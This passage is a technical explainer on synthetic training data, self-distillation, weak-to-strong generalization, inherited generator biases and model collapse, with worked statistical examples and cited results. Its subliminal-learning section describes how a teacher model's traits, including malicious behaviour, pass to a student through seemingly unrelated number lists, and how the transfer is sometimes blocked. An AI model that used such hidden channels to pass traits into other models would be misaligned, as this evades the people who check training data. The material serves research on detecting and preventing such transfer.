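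Format explains some of the benefit. Conversation makes up less than 3 percent of web text, while people mostly use language models by asking questions. When DatologyAI raised the share of real conversational text, such as question-and-answer forums, benchmark accuracy improved only modestly, and further increases helped less and less. Training on summaries scored 1.2 points higher than training on repeated text, which suggests that packing the content into fewer words also helps. None of these tests fully isolates a single effect, because a rewritten page can differ from the original in knowledge, format and density at once.

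For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic data came from a 7-billion-parameter model, which either rewrote web pages or wrote textbook chapters from keywords. They measured how well the new models predicted real text from a range of sources, rather than benchmark accuracy, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to practice in answering questions.

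Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on web text. But a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster when the amount of data was large. Training on textbooks alone gave clearly worse predictions than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds never did.

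These models had a fixed amount of training text, so each synthetic token took the place of a real one. In the example of the regional mean, replacing real observations with draws could never help, because the draws were just as noisy and also biased. Replacement can help only if a synthetic token is more useful than a real one in some respect. This is plausible here because Kang and colleagues started from unfiltered web pages and asked for rewrites in clear, well-organised English. They compare this kind of rewriting to aggressive filtering, so filtering the real pages might provide some of the speed-up with less compute. The DatologyAI experiments started from pages that were already good and still showed a gain, so cleaning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

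In a finer search, the best share of synthetic text was always below half. For pages rewritten in a clearer style, it was about 30 percent at every scale. For pages turned into questions and answers, it fell from about 50 to 30 percent as models and datasets grew, as expected from a source with a fixed bias. For synthetic textbooks, it rose from under 5 percent, which a fixed bias does not explain. Similarity to the test text also did not predict which data worked best. The web pages had word frequencies closer to those of the test text than the synthetic text did, but models trained on mixtures of the two made better predictions.

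Using a larger generator improved the training text only up to a point. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's text was better than the 3-billion one's, but the 70-billion model's was no better still, and for the clearer style it was worse. *BeyondWeb* reports little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters, and the Gemma model that Niklaus and colleagues used had only 1 billion. This suggests that the learner did not benefit mainly from the generator's knowledge, since larger models would then be expected to have an advantage. But the prompts asked for rewriting, not new facts, and Kang and colleagues' learner in this test was small and trained on only 5 billion tokens. Textbooks written from keywords depend much more on what the generator knows, so these results may not apply to them.

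Two other designs make it easier to tell the explanations apart. In synthetic continued pretraining, a developer takes a small specialised corpus, has a model write many different texts based on it, and continues to train an existing model on them. If the corpus is a company's unpublished manuals, for example, the generator cannot have learned the specific facts beforehand, although its general knowledge may still help it explain them. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining also removes this outside knowledge by training the generator on the same corpus as the learner. Any gain over repeating the real text has to come from making better use of that text.

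## Why can a student outperform the teacher that labelled its data?

When a generator and a learner share the same training data, any gain has to come from using those data better. Self-distillation is the simplest case. A developer trains a model, the teacher, then replaces the labels in its training data with its predictions and trains a second model of the same kind, the student, on the relabelled data. The student often does better than the teacher on new cases, although the second round adds no information about the task. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains how this can happen in a family of methods that includes ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

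### What a second round of training removes

Suppose a school predicts exam results from 51 short quizzes. Pupils differ mostly in their overall level, so the quiz data vary a lot along one direction, the average of all quizzes. The other 50 directions are differences between quizzes, and the data vary little along them. The eigenvalue $e$ of a direction measures this variation. Of whatever pattern the labels show along a direction, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ keeps the share

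$$a=\frac{e}{e+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the teacher keeps 0.91 of the pattern along a direction with eigenvalue 10, and 0.09 along one with eigenvalue 0.1. Training a student on the teacher's predictions applies the same factors again, so the student keeps 0.83 along the first direction and 0.008 along the second.

Each pattern is a mixture of signal and noise. If the signal has size $s$ and the noise has variance $v$, the mean squared error along that direction is

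$$(1-a)^2s^2+a^2v.$$

Suppose the signal is 3 for the overall level and 0 for the 50 differences, and the noise variance is 1 everywhere. The table shows the total error over all 51 directions.

| Fit | Share kept, overall level | Share kept, quiz differences | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, penalty 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.31 |
| Student after one round | 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.96 |
| Student after two rounds | 0.75 | 0.0008 | 1.12 |
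| Single fit with the best penalty, 2.1 | 0.83 | 0.045 | 1.06 |

The student beats even the best single ridge fit because repeating the shrinkage removes much more from the weak directions than from the strong one. A single fit would need a penalty of 12 to keep only 0.008 of the quiz differences, which would leave only 0.45 of the overall level. After the first round, the quiz differences contain almost no noise, so the second round acts mainly on the overall level, where the lost signal adds more error than the reduced noise takes away.

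Self-distillation increases the error instead if the quiz differences matter, for example because the exam is mostly about algebra and only a few quizzes cover it. If the signal in each weak direction had size 1, one round of self-distillation would raise the total error from 42.6 to 50.1.

Mobahi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in neural networks trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. Over more than ten rounds of distillation, accuracy on new photographs first improved and then declined, while the fit to the original labels got steadily worse. The looser fit alone did not explain the improvement, because networks trained from scratch and stopped at the same training loss had different test accuracies from the distilled ones.

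### Mixing real and predicted labels

The student can also train on a mixture of the real labels $y$ and the teacher's predictions $\hat y$, namely $(1-\xi)y+\xi\hat y$. In ridge regression it then keeps the share

$$a\,\big[1-\xi(1-a)\big].$$

A weight $\xi$ of 0 reproduces the teacher, and a weight of 1 gives the student trained only on predictions. The weight can also fall outside this range. In the quiz example, a penalty of 0.49 and a weight of 1.2 keep 0.90 of the overall level and none of the quiz differences, which lowers the error to 0.90. The real labels then have a weight of −0.2. The negative weight helps because the teacher's predictions still contain some of the label noise, and subtracting a fraction of the labels cancels it.

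Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, call this "anti-learning" and show that the best weight rises with the amount of noise. They tested it on image classifiers, training only the last layer of a network already trained on other photographs. They replaced some labels with random wrong ones and trained students on the teacher's predictions alone. The table gives the student's accuracy gain over its teacher, in percentage points, on three sets of photographs.

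| Wrong labels | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

When half the Caltech-256 labels were wrong, increasing the weight from 1 to 1.5 raised the gain from 8.54 to 10.04 points. The students did slightly worse than their teachers when the labels were clean.

A negative weight $\xi$ helps when the penalty is too strong. At $\xi=-1$, the student's prediction is twice the teacher's minus that of a model refitted to the teacher's predictions, which is the bootstrap's bias correction.

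*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) gives a general rule for the sign of the weight. Since $a^2-a=\lambda\,\frac{da}{d\lambda}$, refitting to the predictions moves the fit in the same direction as a slight increase in the penalty. A positive weight therefore helps when the penalty is too small, and a negative weight helps when the penalty is too large. The paper also proves that the best weight improves on the teacher at every penalty where a small change in the penalty would alter the error. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the data.

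At the best penalty, a small change in either direction brings no gain, so the best weight is zero. A student can beat the best ridge fit only if it starts from a different penalty, as the one with a penalty of 0.49 does. Das and Sanghavi say this is possible if the stronger directions also carry more signal, but prove that it is impossible in some problems. Dang and colleagues derive a test based on how sharply the error curve bends at its lowest point. Two of four real datasets passed the test, and self-distillation beat the best ridge fit on exactly those two.

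### Repeated rounds

The best share to keep in any direction is $s^2/(s^2+v)$. A single ridge fit has only one adjustable number, the penalty, so it usually cannot reach this share in every direction at once. Each round of self-distillation adds another adjustable number, its own mixing weight. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) prove in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* that if no two directions have the same eigenvalue, the best share can be reached in every direction with as many rounds as there are directions.

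When all the signal lies along one direction, repeated rounds of self-distillation can divide the error of the best ridge fit by a factor close to the number of directions. If all the eigenvalues are equal, or the signal is the same size in every direction, no number of rounds beats the best ridge fit. Pareek and colleagues saw both outcomes in practice. On air-quality measurements, the test error was 2.01 for ridge regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two. On household energy-use data, self-distillation brought no improvement.

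*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) extends the theory to problems where the number of inputs grows with the number of observations. If $s$ directions stand out from an otherwise uniform background, $s$ rounds of self-distillation give the best prediction of any method that only rescales directions, and fewer rounds are strictly worse. The quiz data have one such direction, so one round is enough. The best procedure generally uses a different penalty in each round.

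All these results depend on choosing the weights well, which takes real labels. Pareek and colleagues chose them on held-out data, while Dang and colleagues estimate them from the labelled training data. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies the case where someone can query a finished model but no longer has its training data. They train a student on the model's predictions for new inputs, then combine the predictions of student and teacher. The best combination beats the teacher for almost any choice of penalties. They cannot find the right weight from the teacher's outputs and the unlabelled inputs alone, because these are compatible with different true relationships between inputs and labels, but they can estimate it with a small set of real labels.

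### Probabilities as training targets

Menon and colleagues gave another reason for distillation in 2021, which applies to classification. An ordinary label names one class, while a teacher's soft label gives a probability for each class. Suppose 90 percent of patients with certain symptoms have flu. A patient's record contains a 1 for flu or a 0 for something else, and this target has a variance of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. The true probability, 0.9, has the same average and no variance. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that the benefit follows from the law of total variance. For a patient with symptoms $x$,

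$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{loss})=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid x]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\text{loss}\mid x)\big].$$

Replacing the recorded label with the true probability removes the last term and leaves the expected loss unchanged.

A real teacher only has an estimate of the probability. If it gives these patients a probability of 0.8, the squared error of the target is 0.01, much less than the average of 0.09 for a recorded label. But the teacher makes the same error for every such patient, whereas the noise in the recorded labels averages out. With nine patients, the average of the labels is as accurate as the teacher's estimate, and with 100, its squared error is about 11 times smaller.

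A more accurate classifier is therefore not always a better teacher, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out. If one teacher puts the chance of flu at 0.88 and another at 0.999, they make the same diagnosis and so are equally accurate, but 0.88 is the better target.

If the teacher learned from more patients than the student has, its probabilities contain information missing from the student's data. In self-distillation, the teacher learns from the same records as the student, so all it can do is reduce the noise by pooling similar patients. The student benefits if it would have pooled them less effectively on its own.

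### Features that the teacher missed

Neither argument explains why self-distillation can help neural networks when the labels are clean and the classes are distinct. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose that many objects have several features, or "views", each of which is enough to recognise the object.

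Suppose 80 percent of car photographs show both wheels and headlights, 10 percent show only wheels and 10 percent only headlights. A network learns to recognise cars by one feature or the other, depending on its random starting weights. If it learns wheels, it can classify 90 percent of the training photographs that way. The remaining photographs are too few to make it learn headlights, so it memorises those photographs. It then fits the training data perfectly but recognises only 90 percent of new cars.

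Soft labels can pass the wheel feature on to a student. The teacher might give a photograph of a cat curled up in a circle a 10 percent probability of being a car, and the student can reproduce this only by learning to detect wheel-like shapes. If the student's starting weights led it to headlights, it ends up with both features and recognises all new cars. If its starting weights led it to wheels, like the teacher's, it gains nothing. If the two cases are equally likely, average accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent.

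The account also explains why averaging several networks improves accuracy even though they share the same design and training data and all fit those data perfectly. The networks have learned different features, so the average covers more of them, and a single student trained on the average's outputs can learn all of those features. Allen-Zhu and Li treat self-distillation as a small version of this, in which the student combines the teacher's features with those it would have learned on its own.

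Das and Sanghavi's results with clean labels fit this account. Their students trained only the last layer, so they could not learn new features, and they did not improve. However, unlike the ridge theory, this account does not explain why accuracy falls after many rounds.

### A student that knows more than its teacher

In the cases so far, the student was no more capable than its teacher. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels the data for a stronger one. Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. The strong students consistently outperformed their weak teachers. To measure the gain, they compared each student with the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the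 teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the model trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, adding a term to the training loss that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. Weak-to-strong training worked much less well for training models to judge chat answers.

The additional information comes from the student's earlier training, so the student needs the weak labels only to determine which of its existing distinctions to use. Suppose the student has already learned to distinguish two kinds of review, but not which kind the developer wants to call positive. The weak teacher labels 100 reviews of each kind, and 70 percent of its labels are right, with random errors. The majority label for each kind is then almost certainly correct, so the student can classify nearly every review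 correctly.

Two recent papers analyse this in simple networks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose earlier training has organised their internal features by task. It proves that labels from a weak specialist can draw out the features for its task while leaving the student's other abilities intact. Earlier proofs showed that learning can fail from random starting weights. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on them to show that pretraining can put the student close enough to a good solution for weak labels to work. The student then improves until the weak teacher's bias stops further progress.

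A geometric argument relates the gain to how much student and teacher disagree. Suppose the true answers lie within what the student can represent, and the student fits the weak labels as closely as it can. Under suitable conditions,

$$\text{teacher's error}\ \ge\ \text{student's error}+\text{disagreement},$$

where all three are mean squared differences. If the teacher's error is 10 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 6, the student's error is at most 4. The student has dropped the part of the teacher's errors that it could not reproduce. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to predictions in the form of probability distributions.

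Training for too long can undo the student's advantage, because a flexible student eventually learns to copy the weak teacher's mistakes. In the simplified image networks that *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses, when data are plentiful, the student overtakes its teacher early in training, but its performance later declines.

### Language models with extra context

A language model often answers better when its prompt contains a worked example or comments on an earlier attempt. Several methods from 2026 train the model to keep this improvement without the extra text. They use the same model as both teacher and student:

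1. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, sees the problem and the extra text. At each token of the student's answer, it computes the probabilities it would give to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses an expert's demonstration as the extra text, and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses a reference solution. SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), uses one of the model's own successful attempts, along with error messages from running its code when available.

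A demonstration or an error message in the teacher's context can contain information that the model never had. If the context is instead one of the model's own successful attempts, the only new information is that the attempt succeeded. New information doesn't guarantee that the student learns something general, though. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) represents the strength of the context by how much it helps the model before training. If that help is zero, the teacher starts with no advantage to pass on.

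Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested giving the teacher either a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt or the reference solution. They compared both with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem, checks them, and makes the better ones more likely. Using the critique scored 16.11 percentage points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than using the reference solution. They attribute the advantage to the critique changing the teacher's probabilities mainly where the reasoning went wrong. The critique came from a separate critic model, so it could also bring in outside information.

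In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found much weaker results for two of the methods. They noticed that SDPO's original coding tests used the same problems for training and evaluation, holding back only some of the checks on each program. They split the problems into two separate halves and trained three models for 200 steps. The table shows the change in the percentage of unseen problems solved.

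| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the training problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 23.1 points on the checks used in training and by 18.4 on the held-back checks. The model had learned programs that really solved those problems, but this did not help it with new ones. The pattern was similar in science, where training on chemistry questions with SDPO raised chemistry accuracy from 41.3 to 77.7 percent but lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 16.6 points. GRPO reached only 68.9 percent in chemistry but raised the average in the other subjects by 1.6 points.

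Adhinarta and colleagues also prove that training towards an ideal teacher moves the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the same problem. Their ideal teacher is the original model with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by the same factor, and all probabilities then rescaled to sum to one. If the model solves a problem 20 percent of the time and the factor is 4, this teacher solves it half the time. When measured on new problems, the real updates for the Qwen3 models matched the reinforcement learning direction less well than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it.

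For mathematics, the method from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* improved results, but the reference solution given to the teacher contributed little. Qwen3 models can answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning. The student answered directly, while the teacher had the reasoning mode switched on. Adhinarta and colleagues show an example in which removing the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities, and in their experiments the reasoning mode mattered substantially more than the solution. The student mostly learned to use the model's existing ability in its direct answers.

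*Phantom Gains* (2026) tested models for new abilities on problems that the original model had failed to solve in repeated attempts. Models trained on their own filtered answers solved zero to two of these problems, while models trained by an external teacher solved 8 to 11. Self-training did increase the number of problems solved on the first attempt, but the original model could already solve all of those when given several tries. Only nine problems could test this last finding, because the selection process for the others had excluded any problem the original model could not solve.

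## Which of the generator's errors does the learner inherit?

A learner that outperforms its generator has dropped some of the generator's errors. But a learner that is flexible enough to imitate its generator exactly inherits all of them if it trains on unlimited synthetic data and nothing else.

Let $P$ be the real distribution, $Q$ the generator's and $L$ the learner's. Maximum likelihood chooses the $L$ that minimises the average of $\log(1/L(x))$ over the training data. With unlimited draws from $Q$, that average is

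$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{1}{L(x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{1}{Q(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{Q(x)}{L(x)}\right].$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the learner. The second is never negative and equals zero only when $L=Q$. The truth, $P$, does not appear, so nothing in the training moves the learner towards it.

With a limited amount of synthetic data, the triangle inequality bounds the learner's error. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Then

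$$d(Q,P)-d(L,Q)\ \le\ d(L,P)\ \le\ d(Q,P)+d(L,Q).$$

More synthetic data reduce the learner's distance from the generator, $d(L,Q)$, but not the generator's distance from the truth, $d(Q,P)$. Suppose 60 percent of a company's real customer messages are about billing, 30 percent about delivery and 10 percent about returns, but a generator produces them in the proportions 70, 28 and 2. The generator is then 10 percentage points from the truth. A learner that estimates the proportions from 100 synthetic messages typically ends up about 4 points from the generator, so it is between 6 and 14 points from the truth. With 10,000 messages, that range narrows to 9.6 to 10.4 points. Estimating the proportions from 25 real messages would also give an average error of about 10 points, so even an unlimited synthetic file has an effective sample size of about 25.

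### Random and systematic errors

A classifier only has to find the most probable label for each input rather than learn the whole distribution, so it can recover from some labelling errors.

Suppose, as in the weak-to-strong example, that a model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 30 percent of them wrong at random. If a fraction $p$ of some kind of review is positive, the model labels this fraction positive:

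$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p.$$

This is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so with enough examples the most frequent label is still the right one. But the learner's probabilities are wrong unless the analyst knows the error rate and inverts the formula. Without that correction, the learner would estimate a 90 percent chance of a positive review as 66 percent.

Now suppose the model takes sarcasm literally, so it mislabels every sarcastic review and labels every other review correctly. Thirty percent of the reviews are sarcastic. A learner that can recognise sarcasm will learn the same wrong rule, and more reviews will only make it more certain. The table compares four labellers with the same accuracy. It assumes unlimited labels and a learner that can tell the groups apart and always gives each group its most frequent label.

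| Where the labeller goes wrong | Labeller's accuracy | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of all reviews | 70% | 100% |
| 40% of the reviews in three-quarters of the file | 70% | 100% |
| 60% of the reviews in half of the file | 70% | 50% |
| All of the reviews in 30% of the file | 70% | 70% |

The learner corrects the labeller's errors on any kind of review that the labeller gets right more than half the time, but makes more errors than the labeller on kinds that the labeller usually but not always gets wrong. The labeller's overall accuracy therefore doesn't predict the learner's. Real labels for a few reviews of each kind would be more informative.

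An error counts as random here only if the learner cannot predict it from the input. Language models often repeat a mistake on similar inputs, and a learner of similar design may well detect the input features that trigger it.

### Averaging over several generators

If different generators make different errors, averaging their outputs removes part of the error. Suppose each of $K$ generators makes an error with variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is

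$$\frac{1}{K^2}\big[Kv+K(K-1)rv\big]=v\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right).$$

With $r=0.5$, averaging ten generators leaves 55 percent of the variance, and adding more generators can't reduce it below 50 percent. Correlations like this arise when the synthetic data all derive from the same real data. In the running example, averaging ten synthetic files of 100 values lowers the variance from 2 to 1.1, but the error from the 100 real observations remains.

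Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, work this out for prediction. The analyst fits $m$ generators independently to the same real data, draws a dataset from each, trains a predictor on each dataset and averages the predictions. The mean squared error is then

$$\frac{V_{\text{learner}}+V_{\text{generator}}}{m}+V_{\text{real}}+\big(B_{\text{generator}}+B_{\text{learner}}\big)^2+\text{noise}.$$

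$V_{\text{learner}}$ is the variance between predictors trained on different datasets from one fitted generator, and $V_{\text{generator}}$ is the variance from refitting the generator to the same real data. Only these two terms shrink as $m$ grows, and a single very large synthetic dataset can reduce only $V_{\text{learner}}$. $V_{\text{real}}$ comes from the choice of real data, and the two $B$ terms are biases.

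Using $m$ datasets therefore gives a fraction $1-1/m$ of the possible benefit: half with two, 90 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred. This lets an analyst estimate from two datasets whether more are worth generating. If the error is 10 with one dataset and 9 with two, it cannot fall below 8.

Räisä and Honkela tested the theory on seven real datasets, with up to 32 synthetic versions of each. Decision trees, which change a lot when their training data change, improved clearly with more synthetic datasets. Ridge regression, which is much more stable, hardly improved.

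Averaging may also help in distillation. A Bayesian teacher averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights. In one test in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), such a teacher was only 0.26 percent more accurate than an ordinary one, but its student was 3.18 percent more accurate than the ordinary teacher's student.

Averaging the outputs of several generators does not remove a bias they all share. If each of ten models marks long essays 2 points too high, their average is also 2 points too high. Using models from different developers helps only if their biases differ, which is doubtful when they were trained on much of the same web text.

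### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The errors discussed so far concern the same kind of data that the learner trained on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. To see how general it is, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it:

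1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, actor or politician.
2. The teacher continued short lists of numbers. The researchers removed any answer that was not a correctly formatted list and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists without the instruction. A control student trained on lists from a model that had received no such instruction.
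4. They asked both students to name their favourites.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, while the student trained on lists from a teacher biased toward Trump named him in about 78 percent. Yet a simple classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's lists from the control lists.

More harmful traits can spread in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers from a teacher with malicious instructions, and 29.55 percent of the student's valid answers to other questions were malicious.

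Cloud and colleagues' explanation applies to a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. Let $\theta_0$ be those weights and $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. On an input $x$, the outputs of teacher and student differ by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

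$$\eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\Delta.$$

Multiplying this by $\Delta$ shows how far the student moves in the teacher's direction:

$$\eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The student's training step cannot have a negative component in the direction of the teacher's weights, whatever the inputs are. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a small enough step with a positive component in this direction brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's, which also strengthens the trait.

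For example, suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $w$, which both start at zero. Its answer to a number question is $u+w$, and its preference for owls is $w$. Raising the teacher's $w$ to 1 also changes its number answer to 1. When a student that starts with both weights at zero learns to give this answer by gradient descent, both weights rise to one half, so the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student's number answer were $u-w$ instead, the same training would lower $w$ to minus one half.

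*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only one small step near the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a whole training run. They used small networks with one output for each of the ten digits and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It then recognised 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. About 78 percent of its training steps had a small component in a direction that improved digit reading. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student still matched the meaningless outputs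 just as well.

### Where the transfer fails

Transfer is much weaker when teacher and student differ. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those students.

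| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point therefore makes a large difference, though it isn't strictly necessary. It mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The training text did not mention the animal, but the teacher's probabilities still included its name. Removing animal names from the training loss greatly reduced the transfer.

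A teacher does not always pass on a trait, even to a student that is an identical model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. For four animals, adding the vector directly did not make the model prefer the animal, and none of those preferences passed to a student.

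The acquired trait can also depend on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on lists from a teacher that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard instruction at the start of each prompt. In the strongest case, the student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the prompt included that instruction and 12.9 percent when it didn't, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model. They found no transfer when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small added set. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a Pythia model with all weights trained, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong.

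Deleting every mention of a trait from synthetic data therefore does not reliably stop the student from inheriting it. Liu and colleagues instead penalised the student during training for moving in the direction of the trait, which cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55 to 6.45 percent. But a developer can use this method only against a trait they already suspect.

### When a bias grows in a single round

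A learner that matches its generator copies the generator's biases at their original strength. For a bias to grow in one round, some step has to favour the majority further. Low-temperature sampling does this, like the image samplers whose distortion Neon reverses. At temperature $T$, it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. If a generator makes 60 percent of the engineers in its stories men, choosing the sex in a single word, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share to

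$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2}=69\%.$$

Sampling at a low temperature can raise an output's share from 90 percent to 99, and the learner is then trained on the inflated share as if it were correct. Developers may still choose a low temperature because it makes individual outputs more reliable. In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025), students of teachers sampled at lower temperatures produced more plausible text but covered less of the variety in the original distribution.

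A classifier that always gives the most frequent label has a similar effect. In the film-review example, it raised the error rate in half of the file from 60 percent to 100 percent.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured gender bias in a small Qwen model trained on short professional biographies. For each of 28 professions, they compared how often the model correctly identified the profession for men and for women, then combined the differences into one score. They mainly studied repeated rounds of training on the model's own biographies, but the bias already grew in the first round. The model scored 13.2 after training on biographies written by people. One round on its own biographies raised the score to 15.8 when it had continued the openings of real biographies, and to 16.4 when it had written new ones after seeing three examples.

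Low temperature probably isn't the whole explanation. The sampling temperature was 0.9, which would change a single 60–40 choice only to 61–39, though small shifts can add up over many words. The original model had scored 10.3, so training on human text had raised the bias by about as much as the first synthetic round did. These scores alone are not enough to separate the effect of synthetic text from that of further training.

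Training on model outputs does not always increase bias. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer yes when every word of the second sentence appears in the first, a shortcut that fails on pairs such as "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor". Zhang and Pavlick trained Llama 2 models on examples written by another copy of Llama 2, then tested them on pairs designed to defeat the shortcut. Results on those pairs sometimes got worse, but not consistently.

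Their counts suggest that this happened because the generator made complete word overlap more common but made the shortcut only slightly more reliable. Pairs with complete overlap were about twice as common in the synthetic data as in the real data, and the shortcut was right for 92 percent of them, compared with 90 percent in the real data. When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic examples so that the shortcut always gave the right answer, accuracy fell towards zero on pairs where the words overlapped but the correct answer was "no".

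## What happens when models are trained on model outputs again and again?

Small errors from one round of training can build up when each model generates training data for the next. Developers may do this deliberately, or by accident when they train on web pages that earlier models wrote. Whether repeated training leads to model collapse depends largely on what happens to the real data, at least when nobody filters the outputs between rounds.

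### When each round replaces the last

Suppose the analyst with 100 real observations fits a normal distribution to them, draws 100 values from it, throws the real data away, fits a new normal distribution to the draws, and keeps repeating this. If the analyst knows that the standard deviation is 10, each fitted mean equals the previous one plus a fresh error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The errors are independent, so after $T$ rounds, counting the fit to the real data as the first, the mean has variance

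$$T\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

After 100 rounds this is 100, and the estimate is worth one real observation.

Usually the analyst has to estimate the variance too. Maximum likelihood gives on average only $1-1/n$ of the variance of the distribution that produced the data, so after $T$ rounds the fitted variance averages $\sigma^2(1-1/n)^T$. With $n=100$, it falls to about 37 percent of its true value in 100 rounds. Since the draws become less spread out, each round also adds less error to the mean than the one before. The variance of the mean is then

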